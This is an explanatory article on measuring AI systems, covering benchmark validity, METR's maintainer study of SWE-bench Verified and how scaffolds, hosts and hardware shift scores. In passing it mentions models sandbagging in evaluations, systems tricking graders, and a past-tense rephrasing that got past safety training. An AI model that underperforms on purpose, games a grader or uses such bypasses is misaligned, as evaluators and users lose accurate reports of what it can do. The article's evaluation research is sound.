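# Measuring what AI systems can do when benchmark scores, vendor claims and deployed performance disagree

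## What is being estimated, and from what evidence

AI evaluation assesses what an AI system can do, how reliably it does it, and what difference it makes to its users. Much of the public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standardised tests with fixed tasks and scoring. Benchmarks have influenced the direction of research for decades, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) attributes two turning points to them. In 1987, the AI methods of the day failed to beat simple statistical methods on a speech benchmark from the US defence research agency, which contributed to a loss of funding for the field. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and interest returned.

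People who have to buy, trust or regulate an AI system can compare its benchmark scores, the developer's claims, the documentation, their own trials and the record of the product in use. These sources often disagree. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read and change software over many steps, are a well-documented example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that language models went from 40% to over 80% within a year on SWE-bench Verified, a public test that uses real issues from open-source Python projects. But METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers, who decide which changes enter those projects, would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

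Both numbers are valid because they reflect different checks. The automated test checks that a change repairs the fault and leaves the rest of the test suite passing. A maintainer also looks for poor style, side effects and faults that the tests missed. Because each agent had a single attempt and no feedback, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, does not conclude that the agents are unable to write acceptable code.

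### Four quantities

"How good is it?" can mean at least four things.

Capability is what a system can do under the best conditions a tester could reasonably arrange. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's philosophical account, on which a system has a capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Trying in this sense does not require any inner effort. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives a working version of the test, which checks whether the model succeeds in the cases where its output is best described as directed at the task. A refusal, or a fluent answer to a question that the model misread, is then weak evidence for or against the capability.

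Performance is narrower. It is what one configuration does on particular tasks under a particular scoring rule, and is the only one of the four that a benchmark score measures directly.

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts at the same or similar tasks. Two agents can both score 50% when one solves the same half of the tasks every time and the other solves every task on half of its attempts. A manager can give the first agent the tasks it solves and leave the rest to staff, but someone has to check everything the second agent does. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

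Evaluators have a practical reason to separate reliability from capability. A program that breaks into a server on one attempt in ten already matters to whoever defends the server, because an attacker can retry, but a program that issues the correct refund one time in ten is useless to a shop. The philosophical account, which treats reliability as part of capability, still has some merit, since nobody credits a person with knowing French for one lucky sentence.

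A system's usefulness is the difference between what people achieve with it and what the same people achieve without it. It depends on how long they spend checking the output, how much harm an undetected mistake does, and how well they would have done alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people did when working with it.

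Suppose a company is considering an agent for customer refunds. With careful instructions and the right tools, the agent can handle every type of request the company receives. In its default set-up, it scores 80% on a public customer-service test. When a tester submits each request five times, it gets all five attempts right for 55% of the requests. The company's staff, who read every decision before it goes out, save no time. All of these results can be accurate because they measure different things. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable running alone.

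### Models, systems and the parts of a benchmark

A model is a trained neural network that turns an input, usually text, into an output. People use it as part of a system, which combines the model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and the chance to retry. Anthropic says that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. A chat window and a coding tool that use the same model are two systems with different abilities. Even with the same scaffold, the amount of computing power matters, because current models do better on hard problems when they can generate more intermediate reasoning. A leaderboard row that lists only a model's name omits both the scaffold and the computing power used.

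A benchmark has four parts: tasks, a scaffold, a grader and an aggregate score. In SWE-bench Verified, the tasks come from issues that programmers have already resolved. For each task, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent receives the issue description and the code as it stood before the fix. The scaffold lets the model search and edit that code and run commands. The grader is a set of tests. Those that failed because of the fault must now pass, and a selection of those that passed before must still pass. The aggregate score is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

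A trial is one attempt at one task. Outputs vary from run to run, so careful testers run several trials. Some writers use "harness" for the scaffold around the model, while others use it for the separate software that launches the trials, records them and adds up the grades. What the grader inspects also matters. If an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic advises checking whether a reservation exists in the database.

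### A score as a function

Put these parts together and a score depends on three things:

S(c, w, g) = Σ w_t · p_t(c, g)

Here c is the configuration, which consists of the model version, scaffold, prompts, tools, and budget of time and computation. The weights w are the task mix, where w_t is task t's share of the total, so the weights add up to one. The scoring rule is g, and p_t(c, g) is the probability that g counts configuration c's output on task t as a success. The sum runs over all tasks. A published score estimates S from a limited number of trials, so it includes some random error.

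An agent's score can change widely with the mix of tasks and the scoring rule, even if the agent stays the same. In an invented example, an agent passes automated tests on 90% of small repairs and 30% of large changes. It scores 78% on a benchmark with 80% small repairs and 20% large changes, but 48% at a company with 30% small repairs and 70% large changes. If human reviewers judge the work instead, and accept 60% of the small repairs and 10% of the large changes, the benchmark score falls to 50% and the company's to 25%.

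Changing the configuration can raise the two figures by different amounts. If a better scaffold doubles the pass rate on large changes from 30% to 60%, the company's figure under automated tests rises from 48% to 69%. The benchmark's rises only from 78% to 84%, even though this is the improvement the company would care about most.

Real comparisons have small versions of the same problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* uses 484 because the others do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Leaving out 23 of 500 tasks can shift a score by at most 4.6 percentage points, and usually by far less, so it matters only when two models' scores are close. The gap between the test suite's judgments and the maintainers' is much larger, even though only the scoring rule changed and the configuration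 and tasks stayed the same.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* proposes distinguishing a capability estimate from a performance figure by changing the mix of tasks. Adding easier questions raises the average but should not change the estimate of what the system can do. In the invented example, the stable fact is the profile of 90% on small repairs and 30% on large changes, while the 78% average depends on which tasks someone chose. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) uses profiles of this kind. It groups test items that share a background condition, task type, solving operation and output format into "capability slices", and treats a capability as a consistent pattern across one or more slices. The drawback is that sorting the tasks requires knowing beforehand what makes them hard, and for open-ended work that knowledge is often missing.

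Deployed performance is S measured with the product's configuration, its users' tasks and their standard of success. Reliability concerns the individual p_t rather than their average. Usefulness compares people's results with and without the system, so it is not a value of S.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

An AI system has a capability if some reasonable configuration of it would succeed at the task, so one real success is enough to show that it does. Showing that it lacks the capability is harder, because testers try only a few of the reasonable configurations and an untried one might succeed.

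Repeating a test helps less than one might expect because the result holds only for the configuration, wording and grader used. If an agent fails a task 100 times out of 100, the tester can be fairly confident that its true success rate in that setup is below 3%, since an agent with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 trials only about one time in twenty (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

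Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published scientific results. A researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made an exact match impossible. After repairs, and with a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%. Most of the original failures had come from the test and its set-up. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes similar faults in that benchmark. In one task, the tests look for a specific function name that a correct fix does not need, so many valid solutions fail.

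A success also needs checking. The system may have seen leaked answers, tricked the grader or guessed, and a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time. Even a genuine success is evidence only about that task and closely similar ones, and it does not show how often the system will succeed again.

The asymmetry matters most for dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it hard to show with high confidence that a system cannot do something. In experiments, models have also scored lower in evaluations than in other contexts, which researchers call "sandbagging".

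### Five kinds of evidence

No single source measures all four quantities. The five commonly used sources differ in who produces them, how much they cost and the direction in which they tend to mislead.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it costs | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Academics, evaluation organisations, developers | Much effort to build and maintain, little to rerun | Too high for usefulness; sometimes too low for capability |
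| Documentation | Mostly the developer | Little for the reader beyond time | Omissions, which more often flatter the product |
| Vendor claims | The developer or seller | Nothing for the reader | Too high |
| Direct testing | A prospective user or an outside evaluator | Skilled staff time and access to the system | Too low for capability |
| Observed use | The product's operator, its users, researchers | Monitoring software, and weeks or months of waiting | Either way |

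Benchmark scores tend to overestimate how useful a system is because the tasks are tidy and the graders check only part of what people want. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real usage. Scores underestimate usefulness when the grader is faulty or the scaffold is poor, as on CORE-Bench.

Documentation includes system cards, in which developers publish a model's tests, limits and safeguards. It is often the only place to learn the configuration behind a score, but its main weakness is that it is incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information, such as trade secrets, but readers cannot correct for undisclosed problems.

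Vendor claims are statements made in announcements, advertisements and sales meetings. The seller chooses the configuration, tasks and scoring rule, and has an incentive to choose favourable ones. A benchmark score in a launch announcement is partly a vendor claim, even if the benchmark is sound. That is a reason to discount the score but not to ignore it, because a seller's best case can be a fair indication of capability.

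In direct testing, testers run the system on their own tasks. The weakness of this method is that testers put limited effort into elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. An afternoon with default settings may miss what a specialist would find in a week. Bengio and colleagues point out that red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, frequently misses bugs when the testers have little access or few resources. Small samples also add error, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

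Observed use is the closest evidence to deployed performance, but it is the hardest to interpret. Operators can watch what users do at scale, but Anthropic notes that live records don't show which answers were correct. Complaints come from a self-selected few and skew toward severe problems, which makes a product look worse than it is. Other habits make it look better than it is. People stop giving a system the work it does badly, so those failures drop out of the records, and they may accept wrong answers that sound confident.

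### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a system's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be once deployed. They find that these tests often overstate what a system can do in practice, but they also worry that the tests will miss dangerous abilities. A firm choosing software may therefore need to adjust a score down, and a government judging a hazard may need to adjust the same score up.

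One of the paper's three reasons for the gap is that many benchmarks fail to measure the capability they name. For instance, a model can reach the right multiple-choice option by a shortcut, which makes its score too high. In the notation above, g accepts outputs that do not show the skill.

Benchmark results alone also do not reliably predict behaviour with real users. In one study, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more dependable versions. In a medical setting, another study found unsafe or ambiguous responses among more than 300,000 real interactions with models that had strong benchmark results. The first study is stronger evidence because it compares versions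 of the models, and benchmark scores hardly moved after a change that would have left users worse off.

The remaining reason is that testers cannot foresee every use. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. Better graders and more trials would not have caught this, because the tests did not include requests of that kind.

The review covers evidence from before December 2025, so its list of things AI systems cannot do quickly became dated. Its explanation of the gap has held up better because none of the three reasons depends on how strong the models are.

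## From a benchmark score to a claim about real work

An accurate test score can still lead to a wrong conclusion about what a system will do for its users. Psychologists have studied this problem since at least the 1950s, because they use short tests to make claims about qualities they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence. They use the term "validity" for how well the evidence supports a particular claim based on a score.

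### Validity belongs to the claim

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. From the same score, one person concludes that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another concludes that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim is a small step from the score, since the two kinds of problem call for similar techniques. The claim about expert reasoning also needs evidence about common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems give very little of that. Whether a test is valid therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

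In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl argued, in a passage that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes, that a test needs construct validation whenever people read it as a measure of something that is not "operationally defined". Reasoning is an example, because no instrument measures it directly the way a ruler measures length. Messick later emphasized validating the inferences people draw from a test rather than the test itself, an idea that *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies to the scoring of machine-written text. Kane developed this idea into an argument with explicit parts, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts to machine learning as a four-step procedure. The evaluator states the exact claim, lists the conditions under which the score would support it, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence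 supports.

Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that validity is instead a property of the instrument, which is valid when the quality being measured causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, because Borsboom's is about what makes a measurement good and the argument-based account is about how to justify a conclusion from it. A buyer or regulator will find the argument-based account easier to use, since one score may be good enough for some of their decisions and not for others.

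Of the many types of validity, three matter most here. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence about the abstract quality, such as reasoning, that the benchmark is meant to measure. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the setting where people will use the system. Predictive validity is how well the score forecasts later results. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a failure of prediction in medicine, in which a widely used sepsis warning model did well in internal validation but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj chose their 28 examples to support an argument, so this one shows that such a failure can happen but not how often.

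SWE-bench Verified has better ecological validity than most benchmarks because its tasks are real faults in real software. People usually want to use it to claim that an agent resolves real issues. That claim is about something observable, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion, as opposed to a construct, so evaluators can check it directly by giving the agent's work to the software's maintainers and counting how much of it they accept.

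### What the authors of 445 benchmarks reported

Most benchmark authors do much less than this to support their claims. Bean and colleagues, led from the Oxford Internet Institute, began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and the team used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to cut these to 522. Twenty-nine specialists then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, a specialist answered 21 questions covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

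| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used only artificial tasks, built for the test | 28.5% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
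| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Specialists disagree about 47.8% of the definitions counted in the first row. About 59% of all the benchmarks rest on a concept that is either disputed or undefined. Task selection was also often weak, and 12.3% of the benchmarks used only data that happened to be at hand. For example, a calculator-free maths exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses its questions is a poor test of how a model handles large numbers.

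These percentages are approximate. Two specialists independently reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A paper that omits a justification may still describe a good test. In their worked example, Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, to be generally valid for measuring grade-school maths. They are more doubtful only when people use its results to make claims about logical reasoning in general.

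### Are the tasks typical?

Suppose a model scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified, and someone concludes that it can resolve 60% of real software issues. That conclusion assumes that the benchmark's tasks are typical, that its grader applies the same standard as the projects' maintainers, that one unaided attempt resembles how people use agents, and that the result carries over to other code.

SWE-bench Verified mostly tests one kind of work, fixing bugs. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% ask for new features and 4% ask for existing code to be reorganised. The annotators who vetted the benchmark estimated that an engineer familiar with the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%, and more than four hours for only three of the 500. These estimates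 may be too low. METR had engineers fix six of the issues, and the four rated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though six issues are too few to be sure.

How the builders chose the tasks explains much of this. They kept only issues whose fix also changed the project's tests, which favours small, isolated faults. Annotators then removed issues with unclear descriptions. Programmers have to deal with unclear requests, and they also design new software. The premise therefore holds for small, well-described faults but not for software work as a whole.

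### Does the grader apply the real standard?

Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests, and METR has compared the two standards twice. The smaller comparison (METR, 2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

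METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and one had a fault in its core functionality. The staff estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a change that had passed, roughly a third of the time the original task had taken. The sample was tiny, and the staff did not maintain the projects.

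The March 2026 study fixed both problems. METR recruited four active maintainers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The changes came from earlier Epoch AI runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

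The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, as they do in their normal work, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. For the main analysis, METR sent them only the changes that passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejections. To check this shortcut, METR also showed them 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid fix had failed the tests.

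To measure how often maintainers reject good work, METR mixed 47 of the original human-written fixes, all of which the projects had already merged, with the models' changes. The maintainers accepted about 68% of these fixes, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of issues, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%, meaning they accept its changes half as often as fixes known to be good enough. The test scores need no adjustment because every human fix passes the tests.

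If a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 issues and maintainers accept 25 of its changes, the raw gap is 35 points. Dividing 25 by 0.68 gives about 37, which narrows the gap to 23 points. The five real models have similar averages, with a gap of 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones. The baseline is also rough, because a rate of 68% measured on 47 changes has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. The adjusted 50% above could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. But the invented model would still have a gap of about 15 points if the true baseline were 55%, so there is little doubt that the gap exists, though its size is uncertain.

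The maintainers attributed each rejection mainly to poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to fix the reported problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that a meaningful share failed to fix the problem, a fault the tests are meant to catch.

The mix of reasons for rejection also differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more changes accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also drew more complaints that its code did not work. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate improved little, but many changes that would earlier have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models. Since a badly written fix is easier to repair than one that does not work, acceptance rates alone can understate progress.

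METR also examined whether the gap grows over time. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference is significant only at the 10% level. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, and not enough to base a forecast on.

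METR names other limits besides the lack of feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change include its own tests, which helped the models. But they may have recognised some of the old human fixes, which would raise the baseline and so lower the models' adjusted scores.

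*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, tests the same premise on newer models, without human reviewers. Its 53 tasks come from SGLang, software that runs language models for many users at once. The median reference solution changes 553 lines, many more than in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, each solving an average of 75% of the tasks per attempt.

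For 19 of the tasks, the grader also tests the finished system end to end by sending requests to a live server. Across the 11 models, the pass rate on these tasks was 69.4% without the end-to-end tests and 45.9% with them. Removing any test makes a benchmark easier, so Williams and colleagues also tried removing the same number of ordinary tests on the 12 tasks where this was possible. On those tasks, removing the end-to-end tests let through twice as many extra changes as removing ordinary tests. Narrow tests therefore still overstate how well strong models do on this code. But the study covers a single project and checks only whether the software works, so it doesn't show whether maintainers would now accept more of what passes.

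### Does one attempt resemble practice?

People who use a coding agent usually read what it produces and ask for corrections, while METR's maintainers saw only first attempts, so the score underestimates what a person and an agent can achieve together. The 26-minute repair estimate from the August 2025 study suggests that many rejected changes are worth keeping, but it was a rough judgment about human repairs and didn't test how the agent responds to comments.

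Published scores can also overstate the performance users will see. Some scaffolds generate several solutions and submit the best one, at higher cost. Brand and Denain recommend looking at the single-run score because it is closer to what users of coding tools experience.

### Does the result carry over to other code?

The 500 tasks come from only twelve projects. Nearly half are from Django, a framework for building websites, and the five largest projects supply over 80%. All twelve are popular and public, so models have probably seen their code and conventions during training. Models lack this advantage on a company's private code, and Brand and Denain suspect that an equally complex private project would be harder for them.

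The discount METR found doesn't reliably carry over to other projects either. After the baseline adjustment, the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest changes, so one strict reviewer may explain part of the difference. Even so, a company that took 24 points off every published score would be relying on an average of three very different results. METR also notes that the two projects in its earlier study were large and mature, with demanding rules on documentation and formatting, and that agents may do better where the rules are looser.

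Under Kane's approach, the claim that the 60% model "resolves 60% of real issues" has to be narrowed considerably, though the narrower claim is still useful. The model writes a change that passes the tests for about 60% of a set of mostly small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. Going by METR's average gap, maintainers would accept its changes on roughly 36% of the issues, after adjusting for how often they reject good human work.

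### Ranking models instead of predicting use

Machine-learning researchers usually use benchmarks to find out which of two models is better, a purpose that much of this criticism misses. Freiesleben and Zezulka show that this takes fewer assumptions. If the test data are independent of the models, randomly sampled from the problems in question, and large enough, a score estimates how well a model would do on new problems of the same kind, and two scores can be compared on that basis. This comparison requires no theory of programming ability or knowledge of a particular workplace.

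Some evidence supports this defence. Salaudeen and colleagues say that training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to improve performance on new tasks, and that shared benchmarks have given companies and universities a common measure of progress. METR says its study is not an argument against using benchmarks to compare models.

A lenient grader can also leave a ranking unchanged. If maintainers accepted half of every model's passing changes, all the scores would fall by half and the order would stay the same. The order can change when the accepted share differs between models, and METR's data suggest that it does. METR converted its results into time horizons. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes 50% of the time. Graded by the tests, GPT-5 reached 39 minutes, Claude Opus 4 reached 35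 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 31. Graded by the maintainers' decisions, they reached 2, 4 and 6 minutes respectively, which reverses the order.

METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks cover too narrow a range of lengths, and that differences of a few minutes may be noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on both measures, with 50 minutes and 8 minutes. The Decoder concludes that the study undermines comparisons between individual models. That conclusion is too strong for large score differences but reasonable for small ones, especially between models from different developers.

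A benchmark's ranking of models may not reflect the specific capability it is meant to test. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not. Except for summarisation, rankings agreed about as strongly across different capabilities as within one. Desai and colleagues suggest that a single general ability may explain much of this pattern.

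It hardly matters which of these benchmarks someone consults to choose a generally strong model, but they are less helpful for finding the model that is best at reasoning in particular. The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject, and benchmarks that use a language model as the grader tended to produce similar rankings whatever they were supposed to measure.

Safety benchmarks were less consistent, and those meant to measure the same concept, such as bias or the refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. The accuracy score on BBQ, a common test for social bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may pick John because it is biased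 or because it reasons badly.

All 56 benchmarks use single questions and answers, so the findings may not hold for agents that work through many steps. The models also varied widely in size, with the largest open one more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. Models that different are easy to rank consistently, so agreement between the benchmarks is much weaker evidence about which of two leading models would do a particular job better.

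## Why the same model gets different scores

Small differences between leading models' scores are hard to interpret even when one tester produced both. When different testers produced the scores, part of the gap may come from the testing rather than the models, because two runs of the same model can differ at every step from the prompt to the grading.

### Prompts and settings

GPQA Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets. It has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, so a tester only has to write an instruction, send the question and read off the letter. In a newsletter post on running benchmarks, Epoch AI found that four popular programs for testing models on GPQA Diamond each used a different instruction. The default temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each word, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

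These choices seem to matter little for recent models on plain questions. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with several prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of a single set-up varied by about as much. Older results agreed less well. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to evaluation settings but cannot say which, because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature.

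### The scaffold

Agents' scores are much more sensitive to set-up. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points, and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15.

Developers tune their models to some scaffolds more than others. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, which ended the attempt. DeepSeek's R1-0528 model scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold.

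Weaker models tend to gain the most from a good scaffold. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the non-profit Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. It compared Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, with Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
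| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The largest model leads the smallest by 13 points in Terminus-2, which gives models only a command line, but by less than 3 points in Codex. The smallest model also scores higher in Codex than the largest does in Terminus-2. Someone deciding whether the large model is worth its price could reach opposite conclusions depending on which column they used.

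Scores also depend on how the scaffold connects to the model. Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports scoring 23 points higher on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench through its own API than through the standard format that most companies support. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of its older one. Both companies were promoting the interface that did better, but some interfaces do discard a model's earlier reasoning between steps, which would hurt performance on any long task.

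### Budgets and machines

Testers also limit how much text an agent may read and write, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI allows 2 million new tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, and an agent that exceeds the limit must submit whatever it has. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It therefore reran key models and removed the older results from its default chart. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the effect of the new set-up for progress in the models.

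The computer an agent works on also affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of crashes, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system gave each agent exactly that amount and shut down its container, the isolated environment it works in, as soon as it used more. The leaderboard's system allows brief overruns. The engineers tested six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same model, scaffold and tasks. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit.

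Raising resources from the strict limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks but barely changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising them further cut errors by another 1.6 points and increased the success rate by almost 4 points. Avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that increase, so more than 2 points came from agents solving tasks they previously could not.

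In one task, fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. The limit therefore affects whether economical methods or heavy tools score better, and neither a tight nor a loose limit is the correct setting.

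Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points until the configurations are known to match. This is a sensible rule for tasks that use a lot of memory, although Anthropic tested it rigorously only on its own models. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory added only 1.54 points. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when busy, but they have not measured this.

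### The company hosting the model

Anyone can download an open model, so many companies host the same one and sell access to it. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, four times each, keeping everything else constant. Every model's scores differed between hosts, some more than others.

Many of the causes were mundane. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to do GPQA Diamond properly, and several hosts did not allow that many. In one case, the intermediary that forwarded requests to Amazon's hosting service failed to pass on the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model scored the same at low, medium and high.

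Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. Part of the spread therefore comes from busy servers. Customers of those hosts would have had the same failed requests, but the failures don't measure the model's knowledge of science.

Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Bugs are common in the first weeks after a release, when demand for independent scores is greatest, so a poor early score for an open model is weak evidence against it.

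### The grader

Even a multiple-choice test needs a rule for finding the answer in the model's text. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer is in a required format. Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% under this rule, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it often formatted its answers wrongly. A more forgiving rule would measure its knowledge better, but the strict rule may suit a company whose software has to read the answers.

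Some benchmarks use a second language model to grade answers or to play the customer in a service conversation. Replacing that second model can change the score considerably, even though the model under test stays the same.

### How much is chance?

Some of the variation between scores is sampling error, which arises because a test contains a limited number of questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

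SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the one a much larger set of similar questions would give. For a model that scores 77% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 71% to 83%. Halving the error would take four times as many questions.

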